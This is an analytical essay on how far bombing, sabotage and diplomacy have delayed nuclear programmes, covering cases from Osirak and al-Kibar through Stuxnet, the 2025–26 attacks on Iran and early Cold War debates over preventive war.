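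By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. The former weapons inspector David Albright later estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. The invasion led to the Gulf War of 1991, and UN inspectors dismantled the programme afterwards.

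### The case for the raid

The raid on Iraq's reactor did not eliminate Saddam's nuclear ambitions, as the history of the 1980s plainly shows. Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots, wrote in 2025 that it did, a claim the Libertarian Institute quotes and disputes. Tamsett argues more convincingly that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. The final report of the American-led search for Iraq's weapons after 2003 supports the first part of his argument. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), it traces Iraq's secret enrichment work to the loss of the reactor and the failure to replace it.

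Tamsett's argument holds only if Iraq would have built a plutonium bomb before 1991 had Israel not attacked. Hamza claimed that it would have had one by 1990. But in 1991 Iraq's scientists still hadn't solved several problems common to plutonium and uranium bombs, including how to make the shaped explosives that compress the core and the device that starts the chain reaction. Reiter points out that Hamza's claim implies a small team would have solved these problems sooner than a team many times larger.

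Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, offered a more modest defence, arguing that the delay only had to last until the Gulf War. That describes what happened fairly if there was a delay, but his defence of the decision relies on luck, since nobody in 1981 could have known that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later and lose.

The raid probably delayed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only slightly, and may even have sped it up. The effect is uncertain mainly because Iraq ran the programme so badly. The programme's staff may have grown seventeenfold, but its work clearly did not speed up as much. A better organised state with the same anger and money might have built a bomb within a few years of the raid.

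Israel faced few serious consequences for the attack. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not strike back. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, the IAEA suspended technical help to Israel, and the United States held up a delivery of F-16s for a few months. Begin's party won an election three weeks later. *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, in The National Interest, notes that Iraq's invasion of Kuwait later improved the raid's reputation abroad. The mild consequences make even a short delay to an Iraqi bomb easier to justify, but they don't justify the attack if it brought a bomb closer.

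### Why Syria did not rebuild

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. The following April, American officials said that it had housed a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, cleared the site and put up another building. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the original had very likely been a reactor. Syria is not known to have started another.

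Secrecy helped Israel when it attacked Syria's reactor at al-Kibar. Iraq had bought Osirak openly, and Israel announced its raid there the next day, so Saddam was publicly humiliated. Syria had never declared al-Kibar, so protesting too loudly would have drawn attention to what it was hiding. Israel didn't officially admit to the attack until 2018, and that silence let President Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating.

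The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps give simpler reasons in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012). They write that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place, depended heavily on foreign help and lacked the skilled people to rebuild quickly. Syria was the weaker of the two. Yiftah Shapir, an Israeli defence analyst, told +972 Magazine that a Syrian nuclear weapon would have taken decades and thousands of technicians whom Syria did not have. If he was right, the programme at al-Kibar was easy to stop, but there was also less reason to stop it.

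Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and in 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured the area around the site. The war probably ruled out any later revival, so we cannot know how long the raid alone would have held Syria back. But Syria did not rebuild in the more than three years between the raid and the war, and a reactor completed in 2008 could have been producing plutonium during that time. *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) judges that both Israeli raids set back young programmes. That claim is much easier to defend for Syria than for Iraq.

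### Heavy water in Norway

During the Second World War the Allies attacked the Vemork plant in occupied Norway, Germany's only source of the heavy water that its physicists had chosen to slow the neutrons in their experimental reactors. In November 1942 the British sent troops by glider to destroy the plant, but the gliders crashed and the Germans executed the survivors. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos got inside and blew up the cells in which the heavy water collected, but the plant was producing again within months. American bombers hit it in November 1943. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany in February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing Norwegian passengers as well as German soldiers.

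The attacks deprived German scientists of heavy water they badly wanted, which delayed an experiment but probably not a weapon, because Germany was not close to a bomb. It never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction and had no industrial plant for making enriched uranium or plutonium. After tests on impure samples, its physicists had rejected graphite, which was cheaper than heavy water and which the Americans used successfully. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the research to civilians.

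The risk was still reasonable for the Allies, since they didn't know how far behind Germany was. They were also already at war, so they had little to fear from retaliation or diplomatic protest. They could attack the same target again when it recovered, which would be far harder for a state at peace.

### Sixteen attacks

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) studies 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, counting any use of force by a state that was meant to delay another country's bomb. Besides the cases above, these include Iraq's raids on the unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr in the 1980s and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1991.

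Fuhrmann and Kreps asked whether each attack had delayed the date by which the target could build a bomb. An attack can cause delay through physical damage and by frightening away suppliers. They cite France, which refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1981 raid. But the raid may not have caused that refusal, because a month earlier France had elected a new president, François Mitterrand, who was more committed than his predecessors to controlling nuclear exports.

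There is some evidence that the peacetime attacks caused a modest delay. Wartime attacks were less effective, either because they missed or because the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. In 1991 the coalition had command of the air over Iraq and bombed for weeks, yet left much of the nuclear programme intact because it didn't know that many of the facilities existed. Part of the difference presumably comes from how governments choose targets. A state at peace has a lot to lose from a failed attack, so it tends to wait for a target it is sure of, while a state already at war can risk attacking doubtful ones.

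Sixteen attacks are a small sample, and they are not independent, since several hit the same few programmes. Only two took place in peacetime, and in both Israel attacked a reactor that depended on foreign suppliers. If Reiter is right about Osirak, the only peacetime success was in Syria, which later collapsed into civil war. Kreps and Fuhrmann's result is therefore best read as a careful description of a few cases, and it gives no reliable odds for the next attack. According to Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to*, Braut-Hegghammer similarly warned against using Iraq, her own case, to predict the effect of attacks elsewhere.

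### When the delay lasts

The cases suggest that a strike can cause a long delay only if the attacker knows where the essential facility is, there is no second one, the foreigners the target depends on will not replace it, and the target lacks the engineers to replace it alone. Syria met all these conditions. Iraq met them for its reactor, which it never rebuilt, but it had the money and foreign contacts to try a different route to a bomb.

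The target's government must also decide that trying again is not worth the trouble. An attacker can't ensure this by bombing more accurately. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that it is most likely in a country at an early stage, where rebuilding may look too expensive. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists have a career interest in doing so. But Iraq's programme was immature in 1981, and Saddam still concluded from the raid that he needed a bomb to deter Israel.

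Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the attacks that delayed nuclear programmes came well before any threat was imminent, when an attack is hardest to justify to other governments. The attacker also knows least at that stage about whether the programme would ever produce a weapon.

Reiter writes that after the 1981 raid, Iraq, North Korea and Iran began dispersing and hiding their nuclear facilities, so later attackers were less likely to find everything important in one building.

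## What have sabotage and bombing done to Iran's nuclear programme?

Iran spread its nuclear programme over many sites and put part of it underground, so a single raid like the one on Iraq's reactor could not have ended it. Its opponents first used hacking, assassination and explosives, then bombed it in June 2025, and in February 2026 began a war that has not ended. Iran denies wanting nuclear weapons. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe it once worked on a warhead but stopped in 2003, well before most of these attacks. Israel and some experts think it secretly kept parts of the effort.

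The dispute is mainly about enrichment. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains an explosion, and enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power stations and about 90% for a bomb. Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough 90% uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%.

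### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The United States and Israel almost certainly built it, though neither has admitted it. They wanted the machines to break in ways that Iranian engineers would blame on their own work. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that American officials also hoped to convince Israel that it didn't need to bomb.

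Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and David Albright's institute in Washington concluded that Stuxnet was the likely cause. Inspectors counted about 4,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in mid-2009, 3,800 in early 2010 and 4,800 by November 2010. The number enriching uranium therefore recovered within about a year, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew throughout.

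Obama administration officials estimated that Stuxnet delayed the programme by 18 months to two years, according to Sanger. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the inspectors' counts unless Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the RUSI Journal in 2013, doubted that the worm had caused much delay and thought it might have helped Iran by making it more careful about security. A delay of a year or less seems the safest estimate. Stuxnet still did less harm than later attacks, since it killed nobody and started no war. But its makers could not expect the same method to work again after security researchers found the worm in 2010.

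### Killings and explosions

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men linked to the nuclear programme. Iran and most outside experts blamed Israel. A fifth target, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb and within months became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's work on a nuclear warhead before 2003.

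Nobody has a good measure of how long the killings delayed Iran's programme, but their political effect is clearer. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to enrich uranium to 20% and to restrict inspections unless other countries eased their sanctions. Parliament was already considering such a law because in 2018 the United States had left the 2015 agreement, under which Iran limited enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The killing led parliament to pass the law sooner. The restrictions took effect in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have not been inside Iran's centrifuge workshops since, so the agency can't say how many centrifuges Iran has.

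An explosion at Natanz in July 2020 wrecked a hall where Iran assembled centrifuges, and a blackout in April 2021 damaged machines in the underground plant there. Iran said it would build a replacement hall inside the nearby mountains. Work began in 2020 on a tunnel complex, which Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometres south of the plant. Days after the blackout, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, when it had never before gone above 20%. Iran called this its answer to the sabotage, but the higher enrichment also gave its negotiators something to trade in the talks on reviving the 2015 agreement, which had just opened in Vienna.

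Four years after the sabotage, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The sabotage had destroyed equipment that Iran could replace, and the stockpile Iran then built up was the most dangerous part of the programme.

### The attacks of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could have a bomb within a year, perhaps within months, so even on his account the attack was preventive rather than pre-emptive. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb. The IAEA had seen no sign of a systematic weapons programme either, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

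Israel bombed nuclear and military sites for 12 days. One of its ambassadors said it killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Natanz and the Fordow enrichment plant, which is inside a mountain, and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. The IAEA counted seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material and were affected by the attacks, and 13 others that were unaffected. The damaged sites included all three enrichment plants known to be working.

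American officials disagreed about how far the attacks had set Iran back. President Trump announced that the United States had "obliterated" the enrichment plants. Three days later, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback at a few months (Croucher, 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said years and Trump said decades, and a week later the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years.

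The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* gives the most useful estimate, because it covers both before and after the attacks. Reuters obtained it from people familiar with US intelligence. US agencies thought that before the attacks Iran could have built a bomb in three to six months, and that afterwards it would need nine months to a year, a delay of about six months. Speakers may disagree partly because they were measuring different things. Rebuilding three enrichment plants could well take years, while making one bomb from uranium already enriched to 60% would need only a small, hidden plant and people who knew how to build the weapon.

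That uranium is the most important thing the attacks have left unresolved. The whole stock would fit in a few lorries, and nobody outside Iran has verified where it is. The IAEA believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, and in early 2026 it saw regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel entrance there. If the rest survived and Iran can reach it, Iran has kept the product of years of enrichment and lost mainly the machines that made it.

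### How the inspectors lost sight of the programme

Before June 2025 the IAEA carried out near-daily inspections in Iran, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning and they never went. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

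The IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections might restart, and inspectors visited some undamaged sites. But the UN's old sanctions also came back into force in September, and on 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable" while it faced the threat of attack.

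### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, attended to advise on inspection. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Their leaders' reasons included Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles, its support for armed groups abroad and its killing of protesters in January. Trump also spoke of replacing Iran's government. Officials in both countries called the war pre-emptive, but the nuclear part of their case was again preventive.

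The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, hitting data centres among other targets, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil supply. A ceasefire in April ended the heaviest fighting. The two governments signed a memorandum to end the war in June, but the truce collapsed in July after Iran attacked merchant ships. Smaller strikes have continued. In mid-November, JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported an American strike on an Iranian missile site and Iranian drones over Bahrain. The war has killed thousands of people, including 23 members of the US armed forces by the Pentagon's count.

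The latest war has done far less damage to the nuclear programme than the 12-day war of 2025 did. The IAEA found damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and Israel hit a uranium-processing site. But American forces concentrated on Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry. In May, after two months of war, US agencies still thought that Iran needed nine months to a year to build a bomb. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst who had led American assessments of the programme, told Reuters that the remaining uranium was probably too deep for American bombs to reach. By then, US officials were considering sending soldiers into the tunnels to retrieve it.

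The agencies may have underrated the effect. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that Iran would find it harder to protect a rush to a bomb now that its air defences are broken. Albright thinks that killing scientists has made it less certain that an Iranian weapon would work, because their practical skills were lost with them. Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern what would happen if Iran tried to build a weapon, and neither shows that Iran has become less able to hide one.

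### The position in late 2026

Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. This is good evidence about buildings visible from space but much weaker evidence about tunnels. Croucher writes that Israel and the United States believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain after the 2025 bombing. Satellite pictures show more traffic there than ever before but cannot establish whether there are centrifuges inside, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026). On 26 November Trump named the mountain as the first target if he resumed major strikes, but said that the United States had seen no real activity there.

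Inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station since the war began. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council (The Express Tribune, 2026). In November Grossi told the board that he could not conclude that Iran had kept its uranium out of military use. According to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026), the United States is offering $20 million for information about the programme, and Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, has sworn that not "a single particle" of enriched uranium will leave the country. The reward suggests that the United States has not destroyed the programme.

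### Did force keep Iran from a bomb?

Supporters of the attacks can point out that Iran still has no known bomb. Its main enrichment plants are in ruins, and its leaders must assume that Israel, which found and killed many of their colleagues, might also find and attack a new weapons project. US agencies thought Iran would need nine to 12 months to build a bomb, and about 17 months have passed since the attacks of June 2025, so Iran would have one by now if it had started immediately and everything had gone to plan.

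Iran may not have started building a nuclear weapon. If US intelligence is right, it had chosen for two decades to stay short of one, and force can't fully explain a choice that came before it. Fear of force may have contributed to that choice, because Iran's 2003 halt in weapons work followed the American invasion of Iraq and the exposure of the Natanz plant. That would support the threat of attack more than the attacks themselves.

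Critics reply that force has left inspectors knowing far less about the programme and given Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. They are plainly right about inspection. The agency could see less of the programme after the killing in 2020 and almost nothing after the bombing in 2025, though American sanctions and Iran's own bargaining tactics contributed. The claim about motive is plausible but unproven. Iran has escalated after several attacks since 2020, and Saddam Hussein saw the loss of his reactor as a reason to seek a bomb. The strikes of 2026 also killed a leader who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. In Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, blames decades of attacks for the decision to build underground. There is no public evidence that Iran has ordered the building of a bomb since June 2025.

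The 2025 attacks probably delayed Iran's nuclear programme by some months, and the 2026 war probably added little or no further delay. But the attacks and the war also left outsiders not knowing what Iran is doing with that time. Whether the delay was worth that loss of knowledge depends on two things that outsiders can't yet see.

If inspectors found all 440.9 kg of enriched uranium where Iran had left it in June 2025, and no centrifuges running at Pickaxe Mountain or the fourth plant, the fear of a secret dash for a bomb would look exaggerated. If some of the uranium were missing or had been enriched further, the bombing would seem to have started the weapons project it was supposed to prevent. Records of what Iran's leaders decided, and when, would also help show whether the bombing worked. It would be strong evidence that force worked if they had ordered a bomb before June 2025 and dropped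 the plan afterwards, and that it backfired if they first gave the order afterwards. Such records may take a long time to appear. The Iraqi sources that changed historians' view of the 1981 raid came out decades later, after Saddam's fall.

### The delay under the 2015 agreement

Under the agreement, Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges in storage, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The agreement also capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%. The table compares the resulting change in American estimates with the change credited to force.

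| | Time needed before | Time needed after | What Iran would do in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 agreement | 2–3 months | about 12 months | Enrich the uranium for one bomb |
| Attacks of June 2025 | 3–6 months | 9–12 months | Enrich the uranium and build the bomb |
| War of 2026, as of May | 9–12 months | 9–12 months | Enrich the uranium and build the bomb |

The agreement added nine or ten months, against about six for the bombing of 2025. The real difference is larger, because the agreement's 12 months don't include the time Iran would then have needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. Inspectors were also there to notice if the 12 months had begun, and a year's warning is much less useful without that.

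This longer margin lasted about three and a half years, from January 2016 until Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, a year after Trump left the agreement. By early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put breakout time at about 12 days. Opponents of the agreement had warned that it left Iran's knowledge and much of its equipment intact, and that its limits would expire. They had a point, since Iran could have begun adding centrifuges in about January 2026 without breaking the agreement. But the limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much it could keep would have run until 2031. Under those limits, Iran would have held about 200 kg of low-enriched uranium in June 2025, instead of nearly ten tonnes of various grades.

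The comparison does not cleanly separate diplomacy from force, because sanctions and the danger of an Israeli attack probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate before 2015, and Stuxnet may have given the sanctions more time to work. Force has been less helpful since. US intelligence analysts concluded in July 2026 that continuing American strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

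A new agreement would also face the commitment problem, this time on the attackers' side. Iran, Russia and China said in November that full inspections could resume only with credible guarantees against further attack (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). The United States would struggle to convince Iran of any such guarantee, having left the 2015 agreement and then twice joined in bombing Iran during negotiations.

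## Why did leading states usually hold back?

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when other states bombed them. The Soviet Union had none either in the first years after 1945, although it was far more powerful than those three countries. Only the United States had the atomic bomb, and its officials expected the Soviet Union to build one and then be harder to restrain. The commitment problem therefore gave the United States a reason to attack before that happened. It did not attack during the four years of its monopoly, or during the next five, when it still had roughly ten or more times as many bombs as the Soviet Union.

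### A monopoly with few bombs

The table gives declassified American figures and the estimates that the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen made for the Soviet Union.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
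| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

In September 1945 American air planners calculated that a war against the Soviet Union would require at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the number excessive, but until 1948 the country had less than a quarter of even the lower figure. A team of 39 men needed about two days to assemble one bomb, and in 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that summer, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones he sent could not drop atomic bombs.

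### What an atomic offensive would have achieved

In October 1948 the US secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. They assigned the question to six officers, two each from the army, navy and air force, under General Hubert Harmon of the air force. The war plan at the time called for atomic attacks on 70 cities in about 30 days.

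Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) estimated in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that the attacks would kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure or otherwise harm another 4 million. Soviet industry would lose 30–40% of its capacity but could recover. The Soviet government would not surrender, and most of its people would become more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would gradually weaken them.

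These estimates were optimistic because Harmon's committee had to assume that every bomb would reach its target. Another study was examining whether the bombers could get through. The committee was judging a response to Soviet aggression, not an unprovoked attack. Surprise would have helped the bombers get through, but the estimates already assumed that every bomb would reach its target. The Soviet Union had recently lost more than 20 million people in a war with Germany and kept fighting, so the prediction that it would not surrender was reasonable.

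Harmon and colleagues still wanted the bomb used early if war came, because nothing else could do serious damage so quickly. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the findings but considered those on morale only informed opinion.

The shortage of bombs can explain American restraint in 1948, but not in 1954. In March of that year, a naval officer who had heard a briefing on the air force's war plan wrote that the plan would leave the Soviet Union "a smoking, radiating ruin at the end of two hours".

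### The advocates of threat and attack

Groves wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally, but he did not propose an operation. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the Americans to use their atomic monopoly to push the Soviet Union into a world government. In an article of October 1946, he accepted that this pressure might require risking war.

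Russell was blunter in 1948, when he told an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that a war would be worth fighting even though he expected it to ruin Western Europe. Newspapers also reported him telling an audience at Westminster School that the West must either fight the Soviet Union before it had the bomb or submit to it. Russell protested that reporters had misrepresented the speech, and in 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive war a communist invention. In a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had supported it. He said he had expected the Soviet government to give way, but that nobody should threaten war without being prepared to fight.

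Scholars sympathetic to Russell, such as Ray Perkins, argue that he favoured a conditional threat rather than an attack. That describes most of what he published, but his letter to Marseille makes it hard to believe that he would have backed down if the Soviet Union had refused.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who advised the government on nuclear weapons, has a reputation as the most impatient advocate of preventive attack. He supposedly said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The remark is second-hand, from an article Life magazine published after his death in 1957. He certainly expected war and wanted the fastest possible rearmament.

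In August 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The air force suspended him. A few days earlier the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, had publicly proposed a war to compel cooperation for peace, and Truman disowned the idea. In a broadcast on 1 September he called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

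Anderson and Matthews were unusual mainly because they spoke publicly. Historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) takes its title from a term used at the time for an advantage that loses value every year. Trachtenberg found that worry about the shrinking American lead was widespread in the government between 1949 and 1954, and that officials discussed preventive war more seriously than earlier historians had thought. In August 1953, for example, an air force paper warned that the United States would soon be in a position it could not manage militarily, and that the country should decide beforehand whether to accept this or prepare for decisions that might involve general war.

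Trachtenberg argues that the same worry affected policy even though no preventive war followed. American leaders were cautious about widening the Korean War in 1950 and 1951, partly because they thought their forces were not ready to fight the Soviet Union. By 1953 they had many more nuclear weapons and were more willing to escalate. His account makes it more puzzling that the United States did not attack, since its government plainly saw the balance moving against it.

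### How two presidents' governments rejected it

After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, Truman's government reviewed its whole strategy. Paul Nitze of the State Department and his team wrote the resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, between February and April 1950. *NSC 68* predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. It compared four options: continuing as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and building up the strength of the United States and its allies much faster.

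Nitze's team chose the build-up. They thought an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that its armies could still take most of Europe and Asia. They also called responsibility for a surprise attack "morally corrosive" and expected it to make a decent peace harder to build. They would strike first only if a Soviet attack was under way or imminent, so they accepted pre-emptive but not preventive attack. They ruled out blackmail too, writing that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force an agreement.

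President Eisenhower was less certain at first. In his 1953 letter to Dulles about the cost of deterrence, he also wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that he consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real danger. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, objected that this would violate the principles on which the country was founded. Eisenhower rejected the suggestion, and in August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war.

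The National Security Council (1954) discussed a new statement of basic security policy on 21 December. The version Eisenhower approved in January 1955 said that the United States and its allies must reject preventive war and any act intended to provoke war. A later Council paper repeated that preventive war was unacceptable to the United States and its main allies.

### Which reasons mattered most

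The danger to Western Europe weighed on both presidents. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet army had 175 divisions, many of them well below full strength, while the United States had sent most of its wartime army home. According to the text of NSC 68 printed by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Soviet forces that had overrun the continent could probably have prevented another landing like the one in Normandy. An attack meant to protect Europe from a future Soviet threat would therefore have put it at immediate risk of invasion.

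Nobody had a convincing plan for what to do after defeating the Soviet Union. In an August 1948 paper, State Department planners warned that the United States could not expect to occupy and run the whole of Russia. In June 1954, Eisenhower asked senior officers what they would do with a ruined area from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government and a starving population. Without an occupation, the Soviet Union would have kept its uranium and many of its scientists, and could have restarted its nuclear weapons program, as Iraq did after Israel bombed its reactor. The United States would then have had to bomb the country repeatedly.

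General Nathan Twining, the U.S. Air Force chief of staff, said in February 1954 that the air force could now aim to disarm an enemy rather than destroy it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But even if better weapons had disarmed the Soviet Union, it could have rebuilt its forces unless occupying troops stayed to prevent it.

American leaders had sincere moral objections to atomic war, but they objected more firmly to starting one than to the way they would fight it. Truman told his cabinet in August 1945 that he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people with atomic bombs, and in 1948 he said the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women and children. Yet his government planned to bomb 70 cities if the Soviet Union started a war.

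Poor intelligence made the decision harder still. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the following month, so a president who had relied on that estimate to decide how long he could safely wait would have been years too late. The Americans didn't know where all the important Soviet atomic plants were, and often relied on aerial photographs that the Germans had taken during the war. Their U-2 spy planes did not fly over the Soviet Union until 1956.

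Until about 1950, the shortage of bombs and the danger to Europe were probably enough to prevent an attack, regardless of moral objections. The years 1953 and 1954 are a better test of whether such objections mattered, because the United States could by then have destroyed the Soviet Union as a functioning state. But the Soviet Union also had over a hundred bombs, which could have devastated America's allies and perhaps some American cities. There was never a time when the United States could have disabled the Soviet Union at little risk to itself or its allies and only moral objections held it back.

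### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to prevent a Soviet bomb by agreement. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then undersecretary of state, published a plan written largely by its scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer. They argued that inspectors could not police national atomic industries, because a country could quickly convert a peaceful plant to making weapons. They therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. If the plants were spread among several countries, a government that seized those on its territory would give the others a clear warning.

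The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage, after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and then discuss controls.

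The order mattered because each government would have been vulnerable while it waited for the other to act. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed over its mines while the United States still had bombs. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, Moscow suspected that the Americans would find a last-minute excuse to keep them. Even if the United States had scrapped every bomb, it would still have been the only country with experience making them. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have disarmed without any way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

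The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A Soviet veto in the Security Council would have stopped it, and the talks continued without agreement. A better order of steps might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and had good information from spies inside the American project. He probably would not have accepted any agreement that left the Soviet Union without a bomb.

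By 1950 the Americans had also become less willing to sign a ban on atomic weapons. Nitze's team wrote that a ban would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which had the larger army. The Soviet government might accept a ban and then invade Western Europe with conventional forces while the Americans hurried to rebuild their bombs. The team therefore wanted limits on conventional forces at the same time, which made agreement even less likely.

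### American plans against China, 1963 and 1964

China was a far weaker target than the Soviet Union had been. In 1963 it had no nuclear weapons, couldn't strike the American mainland, and had quarrelled with its Soviet ally. Even so, one adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected the first Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. According to the National Security Archive (2001), Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or attacking them covertly.

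Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, followed the discussions through declassified documents. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests, ranging from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, air strikes and a small nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memorandum, thought open force unrealistic because China might retaliate, or might sign under coercion and then break its word. He thought an attack had much better prospects if the Soviet Union took part or at least approved.

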